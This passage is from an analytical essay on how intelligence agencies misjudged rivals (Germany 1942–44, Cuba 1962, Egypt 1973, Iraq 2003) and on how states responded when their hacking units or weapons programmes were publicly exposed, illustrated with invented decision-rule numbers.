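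The Allies found this out through a mission called Alsos, which followed the advancing armies and seized German scientists, documents and uranium. In Strasbourg in November 1944 its scientific head, the Dutch-American physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the diplomat's son mentioned in Einstein's letter. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Some officials wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers, and the mission carried on. In April 1945 it reached a cave in the village of Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's team had built a reactor from cubes of uranium hung in heavy water. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction.

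The Manhattan Project did not slow down, because it had acquired other purposes. In May 1943 its oversight committee had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because Germany would be more likely than Japan to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg find, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan.

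Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had joined only to deter Hitler. He also recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

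The consequences of the error are hard to judge. The project cost about $2 billion, and without the fear of Germany the Allies might have started later and had no bomb ready to drop on Hiroshima. But in 1942 they could not have known of Speer's decision, and underestimating Germany might have lost them the war. Groves's assumption was a reasonable precaution while nobody could check it. By the time Goudsmit did, the project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb to justify it.

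### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began delivering large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that Moscow wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Missiles able to reach much of the United States would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but the agencies considered deploying them "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and thought even a submarine base was more likely.

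Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), an article for the CIA's classified journal. He wrote that the analysts had no direct evidence of a Soviet decision to send the missiles. Observers on the ground supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to mid-October, and the CIA's inspector general later found that only eight could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the analysts pause, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Reconnaissance photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.

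The analysts therefore fell back on how the Soviet Union usually behaved. Its leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and Kent's staff assumed those leaders understood how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. The analysts took the Soviet record as a clear sign that Moscow would not run such a risk there "of all places".

On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. Smith (2007) explains in *The Perils of Analysis* that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the United States would not dare to act if it discovered the missiles after they were ready to fire. By that reasoning, discovery was dangerous only before they were ready.

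Kent and Smith differ over why Khrushchev accepted that danger. Kent speculated that after the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and American setbacks in Laos, Moscow believed that American resolve had softened. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, replies that Khrushchev thought the United States aggressive and mainly feared losing Cuba to an invasion, while the strategic value of the missiles was a secondary motive. Invented numbers can illustrate the two explanations. Suppose ready missiles are worth 100, early discovery means a loss of 100 and the operation itself uses up 10. If q is the chance of early discovery, the average result of going ahead is 100(1 − q) − 10 − 100q, or 90 − 200q. If stopping is worth 0, Khrushchev should go ahead when q is below 0.45. If stopping means a loss of 50, because Cuba may fall, the limit rises to 0.7. On Kent's account, Khrushchev underestimated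 the loss from discovery and firmer warnings might have stopped him, whereas on Smith's he was closer to cornered and a promise not to invade might have served better. Kennedy publicly made that promise in the settlement at the end of October.

Kent insisted that the analysts had reasoned properly. To him, Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles proved that the Soviets had misjudged the United States and that Kent's staff had read the American mood correctly. He wrote that no method can predict when an adversary will make a dramatic mistake, and that "we were not brought up to underestimate our enemies". He also rejected the remedy of always reporting the worst case, because readers would either stop listening or become frightened and choose a bad policy.

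This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not excuse the way the agencies presented their conclusion. Smith points out that the conclusion depended on an untested assumption that the Soviets understood American feelings about Castro. If the drafters had marked it as an assumption, readers could have asked what would follow if it were false. Smith suggests that the government might then have told Moscow explicitly how it felt. Kennedy did warn publicly against offensive missiles in Cuba on 4 and 13 September, but by then the operation was well under way. Absher, who helped draft the estimate as a young analyst in Kent's office, later cautioned that adversaries may not believe how serious such warnings are.

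John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts. On 10 August he told a group of senior officials that the Soviets would take the risk, reasoning that Moscow was unlikely to install expensive anti-aircraft missiles except to guard something more important. McCone was right, but one correct guess is not enough to judge a forecaster without knowing his other guesses. Some participants remembered his arguments as unconvincing, and Smith quotes a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his dissent.

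It is also uncertain how much harm the error did. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, 27 days after the estimate, when some sites were nearly ready and he had only days to act. Kent doubted that a revised estimate in early October would have changed much. He thought the new reports justified only a softer wording than "highly unlikely".

### Egypt's limited war

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. In judging the risk of another war, its military intelligence service assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This rule was called "the concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the government inquiry into the surprise, made it the centre of its explanation.

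The concept was based on good evidence. Egypt had been asking the Soviet Union for long-range bombers and missiles, and a well-placed Egyptian source had told Israel that President Anwar Sadat would not go to war without them. But in October 1972 Sadat told his generals to prepare for war with the weapons they had, and dismissed his war minister, who wanted to wait. He no longer needed to defeat Israel's army. His troops would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the east bank within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles, and so force the superpowers to restart negotiations over Sinai.

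Egypt's narrower aim made war more attractive. In an invented example, defeating Israel is worth 100 to Egypt, the losses from war are 30, and the chance of victory is 5 per cent. The average result is 5 − 30 = −25, so Egypt should stay at peace. If Egypt instead seeks a foothold across the canal, worth 60 with a 70 per cent chance of success, the average result is 42 − 30 = 12, which favours war. A leader who thinks the stalemate itself is a loss would accept even worse odds. An analyst could therefore be right about Egypt's weakness in the air and still wrongly forecast peace.

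Warnings accumulated in the two weeks before the attack. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, that Syria's army was in position for war. On 1 and 3 October Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence section of Israel's Southern Command, reported that the Egyptian exercise near the canal could be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the reports on. Then the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Military intelligence explained most of this as harmless, since Egypt held exercises every year and Syria might fear an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September.

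The analysts had also been right in the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Israel's chief of staff ordered an expensive partial mobilisation, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said war was unlikely. No war came, which raised Zeira's standing and made another mobilisation harder to justify.

Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. According to the Agranat Commission, Israel's high command began to expect war only early that morning, so most of its reservists were still at home. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, by the count in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, and far more Egyptians and Syrians. The commission told Zeira that he had failed to fully disclose what he knew about the evacuation of the Soviet families. It placed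 the main responsibility on him, according to Shlaim (1976), *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*. The commission also recommended dismissing the chief of staff. Meir resigned just over a week after the interim report, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released*.

Some Israelis think the commission was wrong to blame dogma. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, published in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that analysts must work with assumptions, that flexible ones are common, and that documents from the period disprove the claim that analysts held to a dogma. It also questions the commission's impartiality. Hours before joining it, Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, had asked Meir's confidants whether she would make him a minister.

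The objection is right that the analysts were not wrong to have a working assumption. They needed one, and theirs had been accurate. But they do not seem to have decided what evidence would make them drop it, which is the last step in the method of competing hypotheses. Without such a test, they could interpret each new Egyptian move to fit the assumption.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection, and kept economic sanctions in place. Inspectors left in December 1998 with some weapons still unaccounted for. According to a passage that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, American agencies told Congress in 1999 that they had no direct evidence of a revived programme but considered one likely because of Iraq's past behaviour. By late 2002, American intelligence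 judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its partners invaded in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards under David Kay and then Charles Duelfer, found that it had essentially destroyed its stocks in 1991. Saddam Hussein had at first declared only part of his arsenal. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he thought sanctions would last three years at most, so he could hide the rest and wait. In July 1991, after the inspectors turned out to be thorough, he ordered his son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's science advisers, later said the decision had done Iraq harm comparable to that of the invasion of Kuwait.

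Iraq now had less to lose if inspectors found weapons, but it had also removed the means of proving that it had none. The problem grew worse in August 1995, when Kamil fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, the government admitted to more of its past work, including an offensive biological programme. *Misreading Intentions*, a CIA review dated January 2006 and published by the National Security Archive (2012), treats this as the point when Iraq turned towards disclosure and better cooperation.

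Outsiders drew the opposite conclusion from the disclosures, reasoning that since Iraq had admitted to hiding things, it could probably hide more. Inspectors became more suspicious, and Iraq's leaders became more convinced that inspections would never end the sanctions, according to passages of the review in LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread*. The SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) relates that the CIA's reviewers admitted analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995.

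Bayes' theorem shows how a reputation for deception can protect a mistaken belief. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpile. If the analyst thinks Iraq is so good at hiding weapons that inspectors would miss them nine times in ten, her estimate falls only to 78 per cent. If she thinks they would miss them three times in ten, it falls to 55. These probabilities are invented, but the small change in the first case would look stubborn to anyone with more confidence in the inspectors.

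Even Iraq's genuine compliance could look like concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the United Nations an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove mentions of nerve agents. A Pentagon study later concluded that Iraqi units had been clearing away the remains of old programmes, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

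The Iraq Survey Group offers several reasons why Saddam never cleared up the doubt. He considered Iran his main enemy. According to the group's chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, he believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved his government from Iran in the 1980s and kept American forces from advancing on Baghdad in 1991. He therefore had some reason to let Iran think he was still armed. After his capture, he told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American reactions to his refusal to admit inspectors.

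He also had other secrets to protect. Before inspections, his security service hid papers about his family, photographs of senior officials and evidence of human rights abuses. From outside, this looked like hiding weapons. He saw little to gain from openness, and often asked his ministers whether they preferred sanctions with inspectors or without them.

A deliberate bluff fits the years without inspectors better than the final months. In December 2002 Saddam told his commanders to cooperate completely. About two months earlier he had asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" Some of them weren't sure he was telling the truth. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran the military industries, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why President Bush would make such threats without solid information. The survey group acknowledges that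 much of this evidence comes from prisoners who feared prosecution and had reason to present themselves well.

American analysts were largely right about what Saddam wanted. The group concluded that he meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions had gone, and in 2002 he was producing a missile that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. But the analysts wrongly inferred from his wish to rebuild that he was already doing so. Duelfer himself had expected to find more, but he later called the readmission of inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, PBS (2004) reported.

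Saddam also misjudged his rival. He thought the CIA was much better informed than it was, and expected to the end that he could reach a deal, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. The war killed 4,486 American troops, 318 from allied countries and an untold number of Iraqis, by Time's count. Historians disagree about whether the United States would have invaded with better intelligence, so these deaths can't all be attributed to the intelligence estimate.

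### The wrong term in each case

The table compares the assessors' view of each rival with the rival's own calculation and shows which term of the decision rule best explains the difference.

| Case | What assessors believed | How the rival saw it | Wrong term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | It would put its full industry behind a bomb | A bomb would come too late and take resources from the front | p too high, c too low |
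| Soviet Union, 1962 | It knew that missiles in Cuba would bring an American attack | Finished missiles would prevent an attack, and without them Cuba might fall | L too high, and perhaps U |
| Egypt, 1973 | War made no sense without the aircraft to defeat Israel | A small advance would restart diplomacy | V too low for a limited war |
| Iraq, 2003 | It would keep weapons and trust in its skill at hiding them | Discovery would prolong sanctions, and the weapons could wait | q and L too low |

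None of the four explanations depends on an unusual appetite for risk. However, with six terms to adjust, an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find a combination that produces it. The table is safest as a list of questions the assessors could have asked at the time, such as what Sadat would count as success.

### Mirror-imaging as an explanation

People who study intelligence failures often blame mirror-imaging. For this explanation to be useful, the mistaken forecast should match what the assessors would have done in the rival's position, and evidence about the rival should have pointed to a different forecast.

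The German case meets the first condition. Allied scientists thought a bomb was possible within a few years and built one, and they expected Heisenberg to try. The Germans also judged their rivals by themselves, but underestimated them. British intelligence was secretly recording ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, when they heard that the Americans had bombed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, because he had assumed that what his own team found so hard was beyond the Americans too. But it is doubtful that the case meets the second condition, because until late 1944 the Allies had little evidence about German decisions, and Groves had chosen to assume the worst.

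The charge is only partly true for Cuba. Smith describes the analysts' image of Khrushchev as a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor", one who understood American opinion as an American would. But the analysts argued mainly from the Soviet Union's past caution, which is evidence about Soviet leaders. Kent resented the suggestion that his staff had never tried to see through Soviet eyes, and he doubted that trying harder would have helped. He described an intelligence service that hired former communists to imitate the Kremlin and got flawless Marxist answers that no real Soviet leader would have considered.

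One mistake is to assume that a rival wants what the assessor wants, and another is to assume that it knows what the assessor knows. Kent's staff understood fairly well that Moscow wanted to protect Castro, but misjudged what Moscow believed about Washington. Experts on a country can correct the first mistake from its history and politics, but only evidence of what its leaders are being told can correct the second. Kent came close to saying this when he asked whether Khrushchev trusted stolen documents more than his own ambassador's reports.

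Mirror-imaging does little to explain 1973. Israeli analysts took the concept from Egyptian sources, and Egyptian commanders really had wanted the aircraft. Iraq fits somewhat better, since an outsider could easily assume that a ruler with nothing to hide would give inspectors full access. The CIA's reviewers faulted the agency's analysts for viewing events in terms of the American search for weapons and neglecting what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect. But the analysts were misled mostly by Iraq's long record of lying, which was evidence about Iraq and not an American assumption.

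A different pattern fits three of the four cases better. The assessors had learned something true about the rival and kept relying on it after it stopped being a good guide. The Soviet Union had been cautious, Egypt had been waiting for aircraft, and Iraq had hidden its weapons. Knowing a rival better gives little protection against this mistake and may make it worse. Smith uses the term "paradox of expertise" for specialists' failure to recognise a radical change in their own field. A more useful precaution is to write down, while the belief is still accurate, what the rival would do differently if the belief were no longer true.

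### What famous failures cannot show

These cases are well known because the assessors were wrong, so they can show how an error happened but not how often such errors happen or whether the reasoning behind them is worse than the alternatives. Kent made this point when defending his office, whose best-remembered estimate is the mistaken one on Cuba. He claimed that formal estimates had correctly predicted a foreign government's behaviour in hundreds of cases. His office and its partners produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, or 500 to 800 in a decade.

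Suppose analysts make 1,000 forecasts. In 900 they expect the rival to behave as before, and 5 per cent of these are wrong. In the other 100 they predict a break with the past, and 30 per cent of these are wrong. That gives 45 failures from trusting precedent and 30 from predicting a break. A historian who collected only the failures would find that most came from trusting precedent, and might advise analysts to trust it less, although forecasts based on it were wrong one-sixth as often as the others. Advice drawn from failures alone therefore needs checking against the successes.

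Kent did not publish his count of successes, so his claim is weak evidence by itself. The Canadian study of intelligence forecasts supports the general idea that analysts are usually right, but not the specific claim that they are usually right about intentions. After the Iraq war, a review group whose report the CIA published asked whether the agencies' performance reflected one-time problems or deeper ones, which the Iraq case alone could not have shown.

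The four cases also cannot show whether assessors more often overestimate or underestimate rivals, since they include two of each by design. An underestimate tends to come to light when a rival attacks or photographs reveal its missiles. An overestimate can last indefinitely, because a rival that does nothing may seem to have been deterred. The Allies corrected their view of Germany, and the Americans their view of Iraq, only after their armies could search the country and question the people who had made the decisions. Some underestimates also last, and Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological programme for years without a surprise to correct them. Even so, the known failures probably include too few overestimates, so a list of them would make assessors look more complacent about rivals than they are.

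## What governments did after their hacking or weapons programmes were exposed

In 1991, thorough inspections frightened Saddam Hussein into destroying his hidden weapons, but outsiders did not believe he had done so for another twelve years. Governments that publicise a rival's hackers or secret laboratories usually assume that exposure will make the rival stop, and they hope to be able to see that it has.

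Here, a state has stopped only if it has given up the activity itself for several years. This matters because a government can close a hacking unit but hand its work to another, or shelve a bomb design but keep the plants that would make the fuel. Pauses and changes of method, two of the responses open to any exposed actor, don't count as stopping, although they may still help the defender a lot.

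### What governments want from naming an attacker

Governments publicly attribute cyber attacks for several reasons besides stopping the attacker, according to Florian Egloff and Max Smeets in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. A government may want to set norms by marking an operation as unacceptable, prepare the ground for sanctions, or make the attacker spend time and money on new tools and on finding out how it was caught. Publication also helps potential victims protect themselves, draws allies together, and lets an intelligence service show that it deserves its budget. Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* separates the aims by timescale. In the short term governments want to show the attacker that they can see it, in the medium term they are trying to establish rules of behaviour, and in the long term their statements may help build customary international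 law.

Publishing details of an operation creates friction for the attacker only if defenders act on them. The more a government reveals, the more victims can spot past break-ins and block new ones, until the attacker changes its methods. Egloff and Smeets point out that an attacker with expensive, previously unknown tools loses much more from disclosure than one that works with publicly available software. The publisher can also lose intelligence, because its own officers or an ally's may have been watching the group through servers that the group now abandons.

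Governments still regularly and publicly attribute cyber operations to other states. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 official attributions, 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. It covers the content of the statements and the reasons governments gave for them, so it does not show how the accused states reacted.

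### Unit 61398

On 19 February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese hacking group it called APT1, short for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable group that stays inside its victims' networks for a long time. Mandiant (2013) traced the group's intrusions against nearly 150 victims over seven years to four large networks in Shanghai. It identified the group as Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, described three of the group's operators by their online personas, and released the group's internet addresses and details of its malicious software.

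Within a day of Mandiant's report, someone in the group had changed the registration details of several domains. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study that graduate students wrote for the bank Standard Chartered, uses Mandiant's later observations to reconstruct what happened next. Intrusions stopped until 25 March, resumed at a lower level, and were back to normal by 22 July, 153 days after the report. The students attribute the length of the disruption mainly to the group's reliance on more than forty families of its own software, which its developers had to rework.

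Observers disagreed at the time. Softpedia's *Chinese Hackers Start Cleaning Their Tracks After Mandiant Report* quotes Mandiant's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, as saying he thought the whole group "just went bye-bye for now". About two months after the exposure, researchers at another company, Cyber Squared, judged that the group had not changed its tactics, according to SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Still Operating, Same Modus Operandi*. Both could have been right about the part of the group's work that they could see. Mandiant had also released the addresses by which it recognised the group, which gave the group good reason to move to addresses Mandiant didn't know. Some of the silence may therefore have been Mandiant no longer being able to see the group's activity. Lockheed Martin's evidence is a partial check on this, because the company was watching its own networks and also reported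 an immediate fall in attacks.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department brought criminal charges against five members of the unit. China denied the accusations and suspended a joint working group on cyber security. No recognisable activity by APT1 followed. The Columbia students doubt that China dismissed hundreds of trained people, and think it more likely that other units took over both the people and their targets. If so, exposure and criminal charges ended the unit's operations, but the Chinese state continued hacking.

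### The 2015 agreement

Chinese hacking as a whole did decline for a time. In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reported 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for the Chinese state. Of these, 182 were on American networks. About 60 break-ins were active in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

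FireEye's counts had been falling since the middle of 2014, more than a year before Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement in September 2015, so the agreement can't have started the decline. Each leader promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Washington had been preparing sanctions against Chinese firms in the weeks before Xi's visit.

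The May 2014 indictment and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces both fit the timing better. The Columbia students describe three changes inside China that could have had the same effect. Xi was bringing military hacking units under central control, which led to a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. His anti-corruption campaign put pressure on officers who hacked for private profit in their spare time. Responsibility for political and economic spying was also moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. FireEye named both China's internal reforms and the American response as likely causes, and described the remaining operations as fewer but more focused and still successful. More careful groups are also harder to detect, so the actual number of break-ins probably fell by less than the recorded number.

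Later events count slightly against the explanation that Beijing decided to give up commercial spying, because its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, seems to have carried it on. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack American technology and pharmaceutical firms that began the day after the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the ministry and to APT10, a hacking group that had reached its victims through the companies that ran their computer systems. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that China "may not intend to live up to its promises", the South China Morning Post reported.

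The agreement also did not cover spying on governments or stealing company secrets for military use, so China could keep its promise and go on hacking. At most, the evidence supports a drop in commercial theft that lasted perhaps two years, which means China did not stop by the definition above. American pressure probably contributed to the drop, along with reforms that Xi wanted for his own reasons.

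### Other exposed groups

BAE Systems reviewed a wider set of exposed groups in 2019. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* reports that a few early groups went quiet, most switched to new servers and software, and retaliation was rare. The Iranian group Operation Cleaver went quiet, but BAE's analysts suspect that it came back the following year as OilRig. Another Iranian group retaliated by setting up a fake website of the security company that had exposed it, to steal passwords from the company's customers. One group posted a video claiming to show how to disable the antivirus program of the Russian company Kaspersky, which had reported on it.

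Naumaan attributes the shift away from going quiet to governments now treating computer espionage as normal, so a group caught at it no longer has to disappear. BAE's review gives no counts, so its "most" and "a few" are hard to interpret. The Columbia study is smaller but more exact.

| Group | Sponsor | Longest pause linked to exposure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | China | 5 weeks, and 22 weeks to full recovery | No recognisable activity after the 2014 charges |
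| APT10 | China | Several months after a 2013 report, and 7 to 10 weeks after one in 2017 | No reported activity after the 2018 charges, as of April 2020 |
| APT34 | Iran | 8 to 10 weeks | Continued |
| APT28 | Russia | About 3 months | Continued |
| APT29 | Russia | None | Continued, sometimes more actively |
| APT33 | Iran | None | Continued |
| APT38 | North Korea | None | Continued |
| Cobalt | None (criminal) | None | Continued |

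Later evidence suggests that one of the two apparent successes was not a success. In November 2020 the security company Symantec described a campaign against Japanese firms that had begun in October 2019, and attributed it with medium confidence to APT10. So the group was probably active while the students were recording it as inactive.

The pauses are also weaker evidence than they look, because hacking groups rest between campaigns. If such a group went quiet in one period out of three for unrelated reasons, two or three of the eight would have seemed to pause after exposure even if exposure had no effect. The students found four. Interviews with people who track the groups helped the students check their timelines, but they did not compare the pauses with how often each group went quiet at other times.

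The proposed explanations for the differences between countries are plausible. China wanted foreign investment and a good reputation, and its spies needed to avoid attention. North Korea was already under so many sanctions that another accusation did it little harm. Russia sometimes seemed to enjoy the publicity, since its operations were partly meant to make it look powerful. In most of these countries, the people named in an indictment were junior staff who could not have refused the work.

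*Bilateral Consequences of Compromised Intelligence Operations, 1985-2020*, Chris Taylor's Belfer Center study of 174 exposed operations, suggests that the diplomatic part of L, the loss from exposure, is usually small. Taylor found no case in which exposure transformed relations between the two countries. It did major damage in 10 cases and moderate, recoverable damage in 16, including the charges against Unit 61398. The other 148 had minor or negligible consequences. Operations that involved violence, sabotage or the private communications of national leaders had the worst consequences. Heavy publicity tended to result from a serious quarrel rather than cause one, so a government probably can't raise L much just by publicising an exposure more heavily.

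*Games States Play in Cyberspace*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes its cyber policy specialist James Lewis saying that the Russian government hates indictments and regularly warns its hackers about foreign travel. He was less hopeful in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024), where he says that naming attackers has no effect because they "know you're not going to do anything". Both remarks can be true, because an indictment can make a hacker worry about travelling abroad without changing the orders he receives.

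### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed a Chinese group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. It had broken into communications, transport, energy and water systems in the United States, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

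This group had much less to lose from publication than APT1 did, because it mostly used the administrative tools already installed on its victims' computers. Defenders could still attack its botnet, a network of hijacked machines that relayed its traffic and hid where it came from. Many of these machines were old routers in American homes and small offices. In December 2023 a court allowed the FBI to remotely delete the group's software from hundreds of these routers.

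Researchers at the network company Lumen watched the operators attack thousands of routers over a few days that December in a failed attempt to get them back. But in November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that the botnet was growing again, and that in 37 days the group had taken over about 30 per cent of the internet-visible routers of two old Cisco models. Denying the group access had worked for some months, longer than most of the pauses in the table, but only on the routers that the FBI had cleaned, and owners elsewhere had not replaced theirs.

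China publicly denied everything. Its national computer virus centre published several reports in 2024 claiming that the United States had invented the story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials made comments that the Americans understood as an indirect admission and as a warning about Taiwan. If that is right, the exposure had some value to China as a threat, though China may not have wanted the group discovered, because the ability to shut down an enemy's ports and pipelines can deter only an enemy that knows about it.

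### Libya, Iran and North Korea

Weapons programmes should be a better test of the claim than hacking, because a bomb is worth more than stolen files and the penalties for being caught are heavier. Three governments' secret nuclear work was exposed within little more than a year, and each government reacted differently.

Libya had bought a bomb design and centrifuge parts for enriching uranium from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and offered to discuss their weapons. In October the United States and its allies intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It let foreign experts remove the equipment, much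 of which was still in its packing.

American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005–06), give more weight to years of sanctions and negotiation and to Libya's economic troubles. They also stress that Washington had persuaded Gaddafi that it wanted him to change his policies and would not try to overthrow him. The programmes were exposed mostly in private, and Libya chose when to announce its decision.

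In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence in November 2007 that Iran had also halted its secret weapons work that autumn, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure after the exposure. This is probably the strongest official finding that exposure can lead a government to halt a weapons programme. But American troops had arrived on Iran's western border a few months earlier, which may also have influenced the decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that some weapons-related work had continued after 2003, though not in a coordinated programme. Iran also restarted enrichment openly in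 2006, claiming a right to do so.

North Korea, by contrast, expanded its nuclear programme after being confronted. It had frozen plutonium production under a 1994 agreement in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew they were secretly trying to enrich uranium. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied making the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

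The decision rule can represent all three. Once a secret is out, q is 1, and the government continues if pV − c − L is greater than U. U is the value of stopping, and L is now the loss from carrying on in public view. The numbers below are invented.

| Choice | pV | c | L | Result of continuing | U | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya's programme | 10 | 10 | 40 | −40 | 30 | Stops |
| Iran's weapons design | 50 | 10 | 80 | −40 | 0 | Stops |
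| Iran's enrichment | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Continues |
| North Korea's programme | 80 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 0 | Continues |

Libya was years from a bomb, so pV was small, and it could expect trade and diplomatic recognition if it stopped. North Korea already had about 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium for several bombs, and it did not trust Washington to reward it for stopping. Iran's two activities carried different penalties. No government could excuse weapons design, but many accepted that a member of the treaty could enrich uranium for power stations. As with the four misjudged rivals, anyone who knows the outcome can find numbers that fit it. The exercise is useful because it separates the programme a government gives up from the one it keeps.

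What happened to Libya afterwards may have changed other governments' calculations. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming Libya had been preparation for invading it. A government that believes this will put U well below zero, and will be harder to stop the next time somebody exposes its programme.

### The Soviet biological programme

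The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty documents for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed diseases for military use, and it kept the programme going after two exposures.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about it the following March, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The explanation was false, but anthrax does spread through meat, and some American scientists found it credible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led the team that disproved it. In 1992 the team established that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on one day in early April. Before that, the Soviet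 government could deny the accusation, and its programme grew during the 1980s.

The second exposure was harder to explain away. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. The British and American governments believed him but did not publish what he said, because they needed Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on German unification and arms control and feared that a scandal would weaken him against Soviet hardliners. Their ambassadors protested in private in May 1990, and Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev that summer.

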